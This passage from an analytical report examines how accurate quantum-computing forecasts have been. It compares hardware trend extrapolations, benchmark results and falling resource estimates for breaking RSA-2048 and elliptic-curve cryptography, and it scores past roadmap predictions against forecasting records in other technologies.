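Repeating the calculation for better machines leads to the same conclusion under the original criterion. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Publish Peer-Reviewed Results on Quantinuum’s Helios Quantum Computer* (2026) reports that Helios has 98 qubits and a two-qubit fidelity of 99.921%. Its gate error is therefore 0.079%. Preskill lists a fidelity of 99.88% for IBM's 156-qubit Heron.

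| Machine | Physical qubits | Gate error | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Generalized logical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 0.3% | 15,200 | 0.007 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 0.079% | 3,200 | 0.030 |
| IBM Heron | 156 | 0.12% | 4,700 | 0.033 |
| Condor's qubits with Heron's error | 1,121 | 0.12% | 4,700 | 0.24 |

Helios uses trapped ions, so it could not have shown whether a forecast about superconducting machines was right. Heron's score is about five times the highest value that Sevilla and Riedel recorded for 2019. The best score for a superconducting machine would have to rise another thirtyfold in a few years to reach 1 by the median date of early 2030.

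The last row of the table combines the largest chip with the best gates. No single chip has both, but this row is closer to what the model predicts, because Sevilla and Riedel extended the two records separately. On that basis the index needs to rise only about fourfold by 2030, which looks possible. The gap between 0.033 and 0.24 measures how optimistic it was to ignore the trade-off between chip size and gate quality.

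IBM's plans could make the milestone even harder to judge. If the two linked Nighthawk r3 chips planned for 2027 have a gate error of 0.1%, the pair will score 1.02 if all its physical qubits are counted, but only 0.26 if the count includes only those a program can use. Even a score of 1.02 would not mean that anyone had made a logical qubit of the quality the milestone represents.

### How well the model was tested

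Sevilla and Riedel tested their method by withholding recent data. For example, they fitted the model to machines up to 2015 and compared its predictions for 2016 to 2019 with what happened. Repeating this with later cut-off years gave ten comparisons. They reported that one of the ten actual values fell outside its 90% interval, as we would expect from a well-calibrated model. However, all ten seem to fall inside according to the figures in their table, which would also be unsurprising.

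The test is weaker than ten successes suggest. The ten comparisons cover only four years, and the record did not change between 2017 and 2018, so there are just three different outcomes. The intervals were also very wide. The model fitted to data up to 2016 predicted between 0.000115 and 0.064 generalized logical qubits for 2019, so the upper bound was more than 500 times the lower. The comparisons tested predictions at most four years ahead, whereas the RSA-2048 forecast extends 19 to 38 years ahead.

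The trend lines are based on very few points. In a typical bootstrap sample, only 11 machines set a record for the number of qubits and only 6 for gate error. With so few points, the choice of starting year affects the forecast. When Sevilla and Riedel used only data from 2014 onwards, the earliest plausible dates became much earlier, which could mean progress had sped up or just be noise. Fitting the trend to all machines, instead of only those that set records, made the forecast far more pessimistic.

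A later paper, *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025), reuses their overhead formula but fits the error trend with a line that about 20% of the reported gate errors fall below. The line still follows the better machines, but the fit uses every data point, so one exceptional result has less influence.

### Later extrapolations

Samuel Jaques, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, has charted quantum hardware since 2021 without fitting a trend. The chart in Jaques's *Landscape of Quantum Computing* plots each machine by its number of qubits and its error rate, and shows how far it is from breaking RSA. Jaques uses the worst error rate reported for each chip, so that a low rate for one operation doesn't obscure a high rate for another, whereas Sevilla and Riedel used the best values they could find.

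In 2025 Jaques put current devices a factor of 9,500 short of the million qubits in Gidney's estimate. Closing that gap would take 13.2 doublings. Jaques added that getting there would require exponential growth, "which we haven't seen yet". This objection to Sevilla and Riedel's forecast is more basic than a dispute about the growth rate, because their model assumes exponential growth. The number of qubits on IBM's chips did grow exponentially up to Condor, but the company later switched to smaller, better chips, which looked like a step backwards on Jaques's chart.

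Like the generalized logical qubit, the two numbers on the chart's axes don't show whether anyone has made a working logical qubit. Jaques noted that the chart therefore changed little in the year of Willow's error correction result, even though the result was "huge".

The number of qubits on Google's own chips also grew slowly. *How to Build a Quantum Supercomputer* (Mohseni et al., 2024) plots three of Google's landmark experiments, which used 9 qubits in 2014, 53 in 2019 and 105 in 2024. The count doubled every 2.8 years on average. At that pace, Google would reach a million qubits in the early 2060s. To reach a million by 2030, it would need to double the count every five or six months from 2024.

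Other technologies have grown at different rates. *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025), a dataset covering 1998 to 2024, gives doubling times of 1.4 years for neutral atoms, 2.6 for superconducting circuits and 5 for trapped ions. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives a faster rate for neutral-atom machines, which grow by a factor of 1.8 a year while their gate errors fall by 40% a year. It warns that errors may fall more slowly once they are well below the threshold, a concern Sevilla and Riedel also raised.

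The table compares dates from several methods. The dates for the two trends in qubit numbers assume that growth continues from Willow's 105 qubits.

| Basis of the extrapolation | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel's record trends | RSA-2048 broken | 2039–2058 |
| Three Google chips | A million qubits | Early 2060s |
| Superconducting qubits doubling every 2.6 years | A million qubits | About 2059 |
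| 1,000 qubits in 2024, doubling every one or two years | A million qubits | 2034 or 2044 |
| Roadmaps of IBM, IonQ and QuEra | RSA-2048 broken | 2028–2034 |

The fourth row comes from *Timelines*, which uses the two-year doubling of Moore's law for ordinary chips. Its starting point of a thousand qubits explains much of the difference from the rows above. Machines of that size existed in 2024, but none had gates as good as those on the best small quantum chips.

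The last row comes from *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025), which extends the companies' own roadmaps. The paper calls those roadmaps overly optimistic, especially QuEra's. *Brace for impact* (2025) also compares roadmaps with resource estimates and reaches a similar window of 2027 to 2033 for the first machines that could break today's encryption. These dates extrapolate from promises, and many earlier promises slipped, so the dates deserve less weight than a trend in machines already built.

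By 2026 Jaques had become less sure that the slow trend would continue. Gidney put the chance of serious quantum attacks by 2030 at around 10%, and Jaques's estimate was lower, "but not by much". Both estimates are well above what simply extrapolating the superconducting trend implies.

### What the Sandia benchmark implies

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) measured what machines could do instead of inferring it from their specifications. The team, led from Sandia National Laboratories, ran random programs of increasing size on four processors. A machine's score, measured in QUOPS, is the size of the largest program it can run with a quality of at least about 61%, where 100% is perfect. Each rotation of a single qubit adds 1 to a program's size, and each two-qubit gate adds 2. Long programs that use few qubits and very short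 ones that use many don't count, because ordinary computers can simulate them.

Helios scored 1,504 on the benchmark and an older Quantinuum machine scored 1,320, while Willow scored 216 and a 156-qubit IBM machine scored 204. Heron and Helios are almost equal by generalized logical qubits, but on this benchmark the trapped-ion machine scored about seven times as high as IBM's. Any two qubits in Helios can interact directly, whereas a gate between distant qubits on the superconducting chips takes many extra steps, each of which can fail. Sevilla and Riedel left connectivity out for lack of data, and this result shows how much it can matter. Quantinuum staff helped design the benchmark, which is a reason for caution, but the advantage of direct connections is well known.

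To find a trend, the team converted older quantum volume results into approximate QUOPS scores going back to 2018. Scores doubled every 1.4 years for Quantinuum and every 2.1 years for IBM. Breaking RSA-2048 would take a score of about 250 million. Quantinuum's Helios is about 17 doublings short, which would take until about 2050 at the company's current pace. IBM's machine is about 20 doublings short, which would take until nearly 2070. The conversions may be off by a factor of two for any one machine, but that is one doubling, which would move the dates by only a year or two.

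These dates are close to Sevilla and Riedel's median of 2050, although the method and most of the data differ. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because Proctor and colleagues don't expect the trend to continue. Without error correction, a machine's score cannot rise much above 1/(2p), where p is its gate error, so the trend should flatten. They would be surprised to see a score far beyond 10,000 on unencoded qubits.

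With error correction, scores could then start to grow faster. They calculate that a superconducting machine with 50,000 qubits and a gate error of 0.1% would score about 270,000 with error correction but only about 330 without it. Some roadmaps promise transformative machines by the early 2030s, which would require scores to grow about four times as fast as they have so far.

The US Energy Department's *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) projects 1,000 to 2,000 logical qubits running at least a billion difficult operations in 2031–2033. The best known method for breaking RSA-2048 needs 1,399 logical qubits and 700 million such operations, so the projected machine could probably break it about 20 years earlier than the trend implies. The physicist Robin Blume-Kohout helped write both the blueprint and the benchmark paper. The two can be consistent, since the blueprint plans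 for faster progress than the past trend described in the benchmark paper, but the data don't yet show that faster progress.

The team also tested error correction by encoding up to eight logical qubits on Helios. The encoded qubits scored 40, against 1,504 for the same machine's bare qubits. The team had chosen a simple code instead of the best one for Helios, so the machine could score higher than 40 with error correction. They propose a stricter milestone than the two used above, which requires an error-corrected machine to set a new record, beating every machine that computes on bare qubits. By that criterion, proof-of-concept fault tolerance had not arrived by September 2026.

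Quantinuum has since reported more progress on the same machine. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) describes a failure rate of 0.0005%. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports a universal fault-tolerant computation, one that uses a set of operations sufficient for any program. Many people would accept the second result as a proof of concept, but neither is a new record on the benchmark.

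### Why the trend could break suddenly

In a blog post, Gidney argues that logical qubits may improve abruptly, using the example of a repetition code, which protects against only one type of error. The time that such a code could preserve its information rose slowly towards one second over nearly a decade, then reached hours a year later.

In Gidney's model, the lifetime is proportional to λ^q, where q is the number of physical qubits and λ measures their quality. Suppose λ stays at 2 while the number of qubits doubles each year, from 8 to 16 to 32. The lifetime then grows by a factor of 2⁸, or 256, in the first year and by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, in the second. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces much faster growth in what the hardware can do. If λ is below 1, however, adding qubits shortens the lifetime, so years of improving the gates may produce little visible progress.

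A full surface code improves more slowly than this because its distance grows only with the square root of the number of qubits, but the pattern is similar. A line fitted to logical performance before the jump would therefore predict dates that are much too late. Sevilla and Riedel partly avoided this problem by extrapolating qubit counts and gate errors separately, then applying the error correction formula. The QUOPS trend does not avoid it, because almost all its data come from machines without error correction.

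Comparing hardware with the blueprint's projections for the next few years will show whether the faster growth has begun. For 2027, the blueprint projects 5 to 50 logical qubits running 1,000 to 10,000 difficult operations. The error-corrected programs that scored 40 on Helios had at most 20 such operations before the test procedure doubled their length.

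## Estimates of the machine needed to break RSA

The extrapolations above mostly measured how far today's hardware is from a machine with about a million qubits. In 2012 the target would have been a billion. The target fell because researchers kept improving their resource estimates, which are calculations of how many qubits and how much time a quantum computation needs.

To estimate the machine's size, a researcher designs a circuit for Shor's algorithm and counts its logical qubits and gates. The researcher then assumes a gate error rate and a cycle time (how long one round of error checks takes) and uses enough physical qubits per logical qubit for the run to finish without an uncorrected error. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* allows for 1,600 logical qubits running for 12 hours, with a million rounds of checks a second. This gives about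 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. Gidney therefore aimed for a logical error rate of one in 10¹⁵ per qubit per round, which gives each run a 93% chance of avoiding logical errors. That rate requires a distance-25 surface code, which uses 1,352 physical qubits per logical qubit in Gidney's layout.

### From a billion qubits to under a million

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking 2048-bit RSA would take a billion physical qubits running for about a day. Other teams lowered the estimate to 230 million qubits in 2017 and 170 million in early 2019. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), which compares its result with these earlier ones, estimated 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In 2025, Gidney estimated fewer than a million (897,864 before rounding up) running for about five days.

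The estimates of a billion, 20 million and one million qubits all assume a gate error of 0.1% and a cycle time of one microsecond. The thousandfold reduction therefore came from better methods rather than more optimistic assumptions about the qubits.

The 2025 estimate requires about a twentieth as many qubits as the 2019 estimate, partly because it allows a longer running time. Multiplying the number of qubits by the running time gives about 1,100 million qubit-days for the 2012 estimate, 6 million for 2019 and 4.5 million for 2025, so the total fell by only a quarter between 2019 and 2025. An attacker who can wait a week would accept the longer running time, since the number of qubits is the hardest thing for builders to increase.

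Gidney's machine would miss the 24-hour limit in most surveys, which matters for scoring forecasts. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) kept Gidney's hardware assumptions but designed new circuits. With under a million qubits, their machine would take 2.7 days, compared with only 3.1 days for Gidney's circuit by their accounting. With 3.2 million qubits, it would take 16 hours. On these assumptions, the number of qubits needed to break RSA within 24 hours has fallen about sixfold since 2019, rather than twentyfold.

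### How the savings work

Gidney and Ekerå's circuit used about 6,200 logical qubits, and Gidney's later one uses about 1,400. Most of that saving comes from doing the arithmetic with remainders. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed that this avoids the need for a register as long as N (2,048 qubits for RSA-2048), which researchers had widely assumed was necessary to compute the powers of g in Shor's algorithm.

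Sharma and Lau give a small example with N = 35, g = 3 and an exponent of 6, in which the calculation reaches the product 9 × 11 = 99. The computer can find the remainders of 99 on division by the small primes 13 and 17, which are 8 and 14, instead of storing 99 itself. No other number below 13 × 17 = 221 has both remainders, so they identify 99. Multiplying each remainder by a constant that depends only on the primes and adding the results gives 8 × 170 + 14 × 52 = 2,088, which leaves the original 99 as the remainder when divided by 221.

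Because the last step is a sum, the computer can process one prime at a time. It works out the remainder, adds that prime's contribution to a running total, erases the remainder and reuses the same qubits for the next prime. For RSA-2048, Gidney uses about 20,000 primes of 21 bits each. The computer keeps only the 33 leading bits of the running total, since an approximate total is enough to find the period. Of the 1,400 or so logical qubits, 1,280 hold the exponent. Gidney keeps that register short by spreading the job over about nine runs, each of which supplies part of the answer.

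The 2024 method used fewer qubits but took far longer. It needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, compared with about 3 billion in Gidney and Ekerå's circuit. Gidney reduced the method's gate count to 6.5 billion, which made it practical.

The exponent qubits spend most of the run idle, so Gidney also stores them in smaller surface-code patches and adds further error checks that cover many patches at once. This reduces the size of a stored logical qubit from 1,352 physical qubits to 430. The 1,280 exponent qubits therefore need about 550,000 physical qubits instead of 1.7 million.

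The machine also needs less space to prepare "magic states". The surface code cannot perform a Toffoli gate directly, so each gate uses up one of these states, which the machine has to make separately. In Gidney and Ekerå's design, 28 factories, each covering 15 × 8 patches, combined many poor states into a few good ones. Gidney's design first grows better states inside a small patch, a technique called cultivation, so each factory covers only 3 × 4 patches. It has only six factories, which saves more space but slows the computation.

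Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed those assumptions and lowered the estimate to fewer than 100,000 qubits. It replaced the surface code, which holds one logical qubit per patch, with denser quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block. The largest such code in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, or fewer than four physical qubits for each logical qubit, not counting the extra qubits that perform the checks.

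### What the smallest estimates assume

Each check in a qLDPC code involves only a few qubits, but those qubits can be far apart, which makes the check difficult on a chip whose qubits connect only to their neighbours. In the Google paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues object that Pinnacle needs ten connections per qubit. Each qubit on Google's chips has four. As of April 2026, nobody had demonstrated a superconducting device with even the seven connections per qubit that a more modest qLDPC design needs. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues add that Pinnacle's codes lack efficient decoders, the programs that work out from the checks which errors occurred. Google has invested heavily in the rival surface code, but these are specific gaps that Pinnacle's designers would have to fill.

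Neutral atoms avoid the wiring problem because lasers can move them next to one another. Cain and colleagues, most of them at the start-up Oratomic or at Caltech, estimate that about 102,000 atoms could break RSA-2048 in 97 days, and that 11,000 to 14,000 would take years. They assume a cycle time of one millisecond, but a recent experiment took several. Experimenters have run error-corrected computations on up to about 500 atoms and have trapped 6,100 without computing on them. The 97-day estimate also depends on running many logical operations in parallel, which the team expects to be possible but has not fully worked out.

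At the same gate error and cycle time, Webster and colleagues calculate that Pinnacle would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. That is nearly a hundred times Cain and colleagues' estimate, a large gap even though Cain's team allows three times as long and uses denser codes, so any single figure for atoms is best treated as provisional. Decoding time adds to the doubt, because *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts it at 30 to 100 milliseconds for qLDPC codes, many times longer than the cycle Cain's team assumes. The paper proposes a larger machine as a more balanced design.

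The smallest RSA estimate with a running time of days comes from the French company Alice & Bob, which builds "cat qubits". These store information in an electromagnetic oscillation that strongly resists bit flips, so error correction mainly has to deal with phase flips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA in 3.14 days. But each qubit would have to go about 100 years, on average, between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the average were only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Doubling the phase-flip rate would have a much smaller effect, raising the total from 22,593 to about 25,700.

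| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Gate error | Cycle time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 0.1% | 1 µs | 1.1 days |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 0.1% | 1 µs | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | 0.1% | 1 µs | 5 days |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 µs | About a month |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 0.1% | 1 ms | 97 days |
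| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 0.05%, phase flips only | 1 µs | 3.1 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 0.1% | 1 µs | 2.7 days |

Even the surface-code estimates assume better hardware than anyone has. Willow's gate error is about three times the 0.1% they assume. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) repeats the calculation with error rates measured on superconducting machines. Its median requirement is 4.6 times the usual figure, and the top of its 90% interval is about forty times the bottom. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, adds that Gidney's layout has no defective qubits, though a chip with a million qubits would surely have some.

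### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and much of the internet's traffic. Each public key is a point on a curve, which the owner computes by adding a fixed point to itself a secret number of times. Shor's algorithm can find that number, and because the keys are only 256 bits long, it needs far fewer gates than it does to break RSA-2048.

In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic curve in 18 to 23 minutes, again with a gate error of 0.1%. The best earlier estimate was about 9 million qubits. If the machine did the first half of the work in advance, it would need 9 to 12 minutes after receiving a public key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might redirect a payment before it went through. Cain and colleagues estimated that 10,000 to 26,000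 atoms could break a 256-bit curve, but the fastest version would take about 10 days.

Google's team withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the team has a circuit of the stated size without seeing it. The proof covers the step that adds two points on the curve, which the team tested on 9,000 random inputs. The conversion to physical qubits is outside the proof and still rests on assumptions about hardware. Secrecy gained little time, because in June Schrottenloher's *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) gave circuits of almost the same size, with 1,192 and 1,446 logical qubits.

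These results partly support Shaw's argument that elliptic-curve cryptography would be broken well before RSA-2048. Attacking elliptic curves is much faster on every kind of hardware, but it doesn't always require a smaller machine. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate about 30,000 cat qubits for the Bitcoin curve, more than for RSA-2048, though they consider this an upper bound because they optimised their design for RSA.

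### AI's part in the reductions

AI's clearest contribution so far has been to the attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes an open contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, tried to shrink the attack's point-addition circuit. A program checked every entry and scored it by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. By late July the best score had fallen by 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion.

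The 86% overstates the advance because the contest began with a poor circuit. The circuit Google withheld already scored about 3 billion. A version of the winning circuit adapted for use in the full algorithm scored about 2 billion, roughly a third less than Google's, though the two teams count some resources differently. People steered the agents, so the contest doesn't show what agents could do alone.

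Other researchers are already building on the result. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a circuit from the contest to split the attack into 102 shorter runs. Each run needs 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,457 and 39 million for a recent single-run design. The machine is only slightly smaller, but it has to avoid errors for less than a third as many gates in each run. However, the total work rises almost ninefold.

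For their RSA estimate, Sharma and Lau borrowed techniques from a team that had used a language model to guide its search for factoring circuits. That team reported circuits with fewer than a billion Toffoli gates. AI therefore contributed indirectly, but with under a million qubits Sharma and Lau's design saved less than half a day. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* used AI agents to write a version of the attack on RSA-2048 that a computer can check. This makes a mathematical mistake less likely but doesn't reduce the size of the machine needed. Denser codes have saved many more qubits, and Babbush and colleagues note that AI has recently sped up the search for such codes too.

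### The effect on a forecast

An illustrative calculation shows how much these reductions can change a predicted date. Suppose there are 100 usable qubits today and the number doubles every two years. Reaching T qubits then takes 2 × log₂(T/100) years.

| Target | Doublings needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 17.6 | 35 |
| 1 million | 13.3 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 20 |

If the hardware doubles every two years, halving the number of qubits required brings the predicted date forward by two years, as much as one doubling of the hardware does. In 2019, a forecaster starting from 100 qubits and using Gidney and Ekerå's estimate of 20 million would have predicted a code-breaking machine in 2054. Suppose the hardware then made no progress for six years. In 2025, the forecaster would still have started from 100 qubits, but with Gidney's estimate of a million would have predicted 2052.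 The predicted date would have moved two years earlier even though every hardware roadmap had failed.

In 2025 IBM missed its target of 4,158 linked qubits, but that same year the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell about twentyfold. Someone who followed only the roadmaps would have concluded that breaking RSA was getting further away.

From 2012 to 2025, the surface-code estimate halved about every 16 months on average. Superconducting qubit counts took about 2.6 years to double, so on this measure theorists did more than engineers to close the gap between the qubits required and the qubits available. The estimates can't keep falling this fast for long, because the smallest of Sharma and Lau's circuits needs 1,271 logical qubits and Cain's team has already proposed machines with only about nine times that many physical qubits. Another thousandfold cut would require a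 very different algorithm.

The lower targets also require better qubits. We would reach 100,000 qubits seven years sooner than a million only if qubits with long-range connections are as easy to make as ordinary ones. If just 10 of today's 100 qubits met the stricter specification, reaching 100,000 would take 27 years, the same as reaching a million ordinary qubits.

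## Whether the errors share a direction

Most missed quantum targets were too optimistic about the hardware, while the early resource estimates were too pessimistic about the size of the machine needed to break RSA. To see whether the errors lean one way overall, we can pool the predictions whose deadlines have passed, both about building quantum computers and about using them.

### Twenty-three scored predictions

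The deadlines have passed for 19 predictions about hardware and four about what the machines would do: Google's aim of quantum supremacy by the end of 2017, the National Academies committee's expectation of it by the early 2020s, the Google researchers' five-year commercial forecast, and BCG's 2021 market forecast. Thirteen of the 23 missed, if we count IonQ's 64 algorithmic qubits as a success despite the changed definition.

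| Grouping | Predictions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **By issuer** | | |
| IBM | 8 | 2 |
| Google and its researchers | 3 | 2 |
| D-Wave, Honeywell, IonQ, Microsoft and Rigetti | 7 | 5 |
| Expert panels and BCG | 5 | 4 |
| **By milestone** | | |
| Number of physical qubits | 7 | 4 |
| Error correction | 6 | 5 |
| Performance of existing machines | 4 | 0 |
| Quantum advantage and commercial use | 5 | 4 |
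| Test chip | 1 | 0 |
| **By length of forecast** | | |
| Up to 1 year | 8 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 years | 6 | 3 |
| 5 years or more | 9 | 6 |

All thirteen missed forecasts were too optimistic. Only quantum supremacy came well ahead of its date. Google announced it in 2019, before the period the committee had named.

The type of milestone seems to matter more than the length of the forecast. Half of the predictions for the next three years failed, compared with two thirds of the longer ones, but the gap would disappear if one or two outcomes had been different. Some of the longest delays were to milestones with short deadlines, such as the 128 qubits Rigetti promised within twelve months.

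These 23 predictions amount to far fewer than 23 independent cases, because they come from ten organisations and IBM's three qubit counts come from a single roadmap. BCG assumed that hardware would improve as fast as its makers promised, so its miss partly repeats theirs. Honeywell missed nothing, and the National Academies committee was too optimistic once and too pessimistic once. The other eight organisations erred only on the optimistic side. If early and late errors were equally likely and the eight were independent, all eight would err that way by chance once in 256 times. If shared problems such as high gate errors leave only four independent cases, the chance is one in 16, which is only suggestive.

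The sample favors famous failures, which may inflate the share of misses. This is less likely to explain their direction, because a company that beat its date by three years would have publicized it.

Most of the pessimistic errors came from people who weren't promising to build a quantum computer. Gil Kalai expected noise to prevent results that experimenters have since achieved. Sevilla and Riedel's model was too pessimistic if error correction below the threshold counts as its first milestone. The bias toward optimism is therefore specific to builders and the people who relied on their plans, and we shouldn't assume that every quantum forecast shares it.

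### Why builders' dates come too early

One possible explanation is that outsiders read targets as forecasts. If that were the whole explanation, genuine forecasts should have done better than targets. But three of the four forecasts in the pool missed, compared with 10 of the 19 targets, although one of the three missed by only about a year. Four forecasts are too few to settle the matter. A better test would be to ask project leaders, when they publish a target, for a private probability that they will meet it, then open the answers after the deadline.

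Companies also have a financial reason to name early dates. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that incentives for accuracy were unclear or weak in most long-range forecasting exercises, and that often nobody had planned to check the results. An early date can attract investors immediately, while the embarrassment of missing it comes years later. D-Wave, IonQ and Rigetti, which began as start-ups dependent on outside investors, missed four of their five targets. The four larger companies missed 5 of 13, but most of that difference is due to IBM. The other three missed three of their five targets. To isolate the effect of money, someone could survey the companies' engineers anonymously. If the engineers expected later dates than their employers announced, fundraising or publicity would be a likely cause.

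Plans also leave out obstacles that nobody has discovered. Surprises can save time, but they more often add work, as when cosmic rays limited one error-correction experiment until engineers redesigned the chip. Undiscovered obstacles would explain why issuers do better when they extend something they can already make, and they fit more of the record than the other explanations do. This explanation also implies that error-correction targets should slip less now that several groups have working logical qubits. If QuEra's and IBM's next targets slip as badly as the older ones, that would weaken it and strengthen the case that fundraising is the cause.

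An easy measure can stand in for a hard one, as Condor's qubit count did for progress in error correction. This explains why a company can meet its target and still disappoint people, but not why Rigetti and D-Wave missed their qubit targets, which were the easy measure. Scoring each roadmap separately on its stated number and on the machine's purpose would show how much this substitution matters.

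Forecasters may also treat the hardware an application requires as fixed. The requirements for useful applications rose as classical computing improved, but those for code-breaking fell, so old predictions could put code-breaking too late. Few of the code-breaking predictions have reached their target dates, while many predictions of usefulness have, so the errors could look less one-sided in ten years. Changing requirements help explain the commercial misses, but not why a chip arrived late. A scorer could separate changed requirements from hardware delays by checking whether the hardware in an old forecast arrived on time even though the application did not.

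These causes can reinforce one another. A company seeking investment has little reason to add two years to its plan for problems it hasn't found yet.

### Accuracy in other technologies

If forecasters were generally too optimistic, events in other technologies should also tend to come later than predicted. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that events were as likely to come early as late. The sample had 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. About 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.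 Experts were best at picking events that would eventually happen, but quantitative methods predicted the timing most accurately.

That balance between early and late probably makes the forecasters look better than they were. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) followed up the earlier work using statistical tests from the same team, and also reported a balance. But Mullins measured each timing error from the date the event occurred, which leaves out events that still haven't happened.

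Mullins checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on technology and five other subjects. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 37% succeeded. Across all subjects, 36% of forecasts made more than 20 years ahead succeeded, compared with 34% of ten-year ones, so the steep fall to 14% did not recur. This is partly because the success rule allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the 16% reflects that report more than experts in general.

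Muehlhauser had commissioned the follow-up for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and found its results hard to learn from. The forecasts in such studies rarely come with probabilities, and many are vague. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" meant thousands of people or billions. The studies also usually lack a simple baseline, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. The quantum forecasts also lack probabilities, but a target of 1,121 qubits is clear.

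A different scoring rule can produce much higher scores. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions about 2020, taken from five sources mostly written in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists assessed the predictions, and the average accuracy was 76%. The assessors could give partial credit, and a fully tested prototype anywhere in the world counted as success. A technology that arrived 15 years early counted as fully correct. The study didn't penalise forecasters for technologies they failed to foresee.

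Kott and Perconti's more useful result is that accuracy differed by subject, averaging 87% for technologies that collect or process information and 65% for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 forecasts from 1967 and similarly found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady improvement computers were already making in 1967. Quantum computers process information too, but in 2002 forecasters had no such trend to extend, so the figures for physical technologies are the fairer comparison.

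In energy, the errors have mostly been in the opposite direction. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked forecasts for six technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from models that extended past cost declines, either over time (Moore's law) or as more units were installed (Wright's law). The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer. But both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because policy and markets changed the whole sector. The errors could be large. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted five years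 earlier.

Nuclear power is an exception. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that forecasts of its cost in the US were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. This is only a guess, but the reason may be that manufacturers make solar panels and wind turbines in large numbers and can improve them with each batch, while reactors are large, complicated and few. Today's machines for quantum computing are more like reactors in this respect. If the guess is right and quantum computers ever go into mass production, forecasts about them could become too pessimistic.

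Experts may also do better when asked about a technology's components. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method in which experts rate how complex those components are, and a model converts the ratings into likely cost declines. In tests on three energy technologies, the projected ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. A quantum survey that asks for a date could also ask which parts of the planned machine nobody has gotten to work yet.

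### How errors grow in a trend forecast

Even an unbiased forecaster will miss by some amount, so we need to know how large a miss is normal. Farmer and Lafond worked this out for forecasts that extend a technology's past cost decline. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock with standard deviation K. Later years don't automatically offset a shock, so the shocks accumulate. Over τ years, they add K²τ to the variance of the forecast error.

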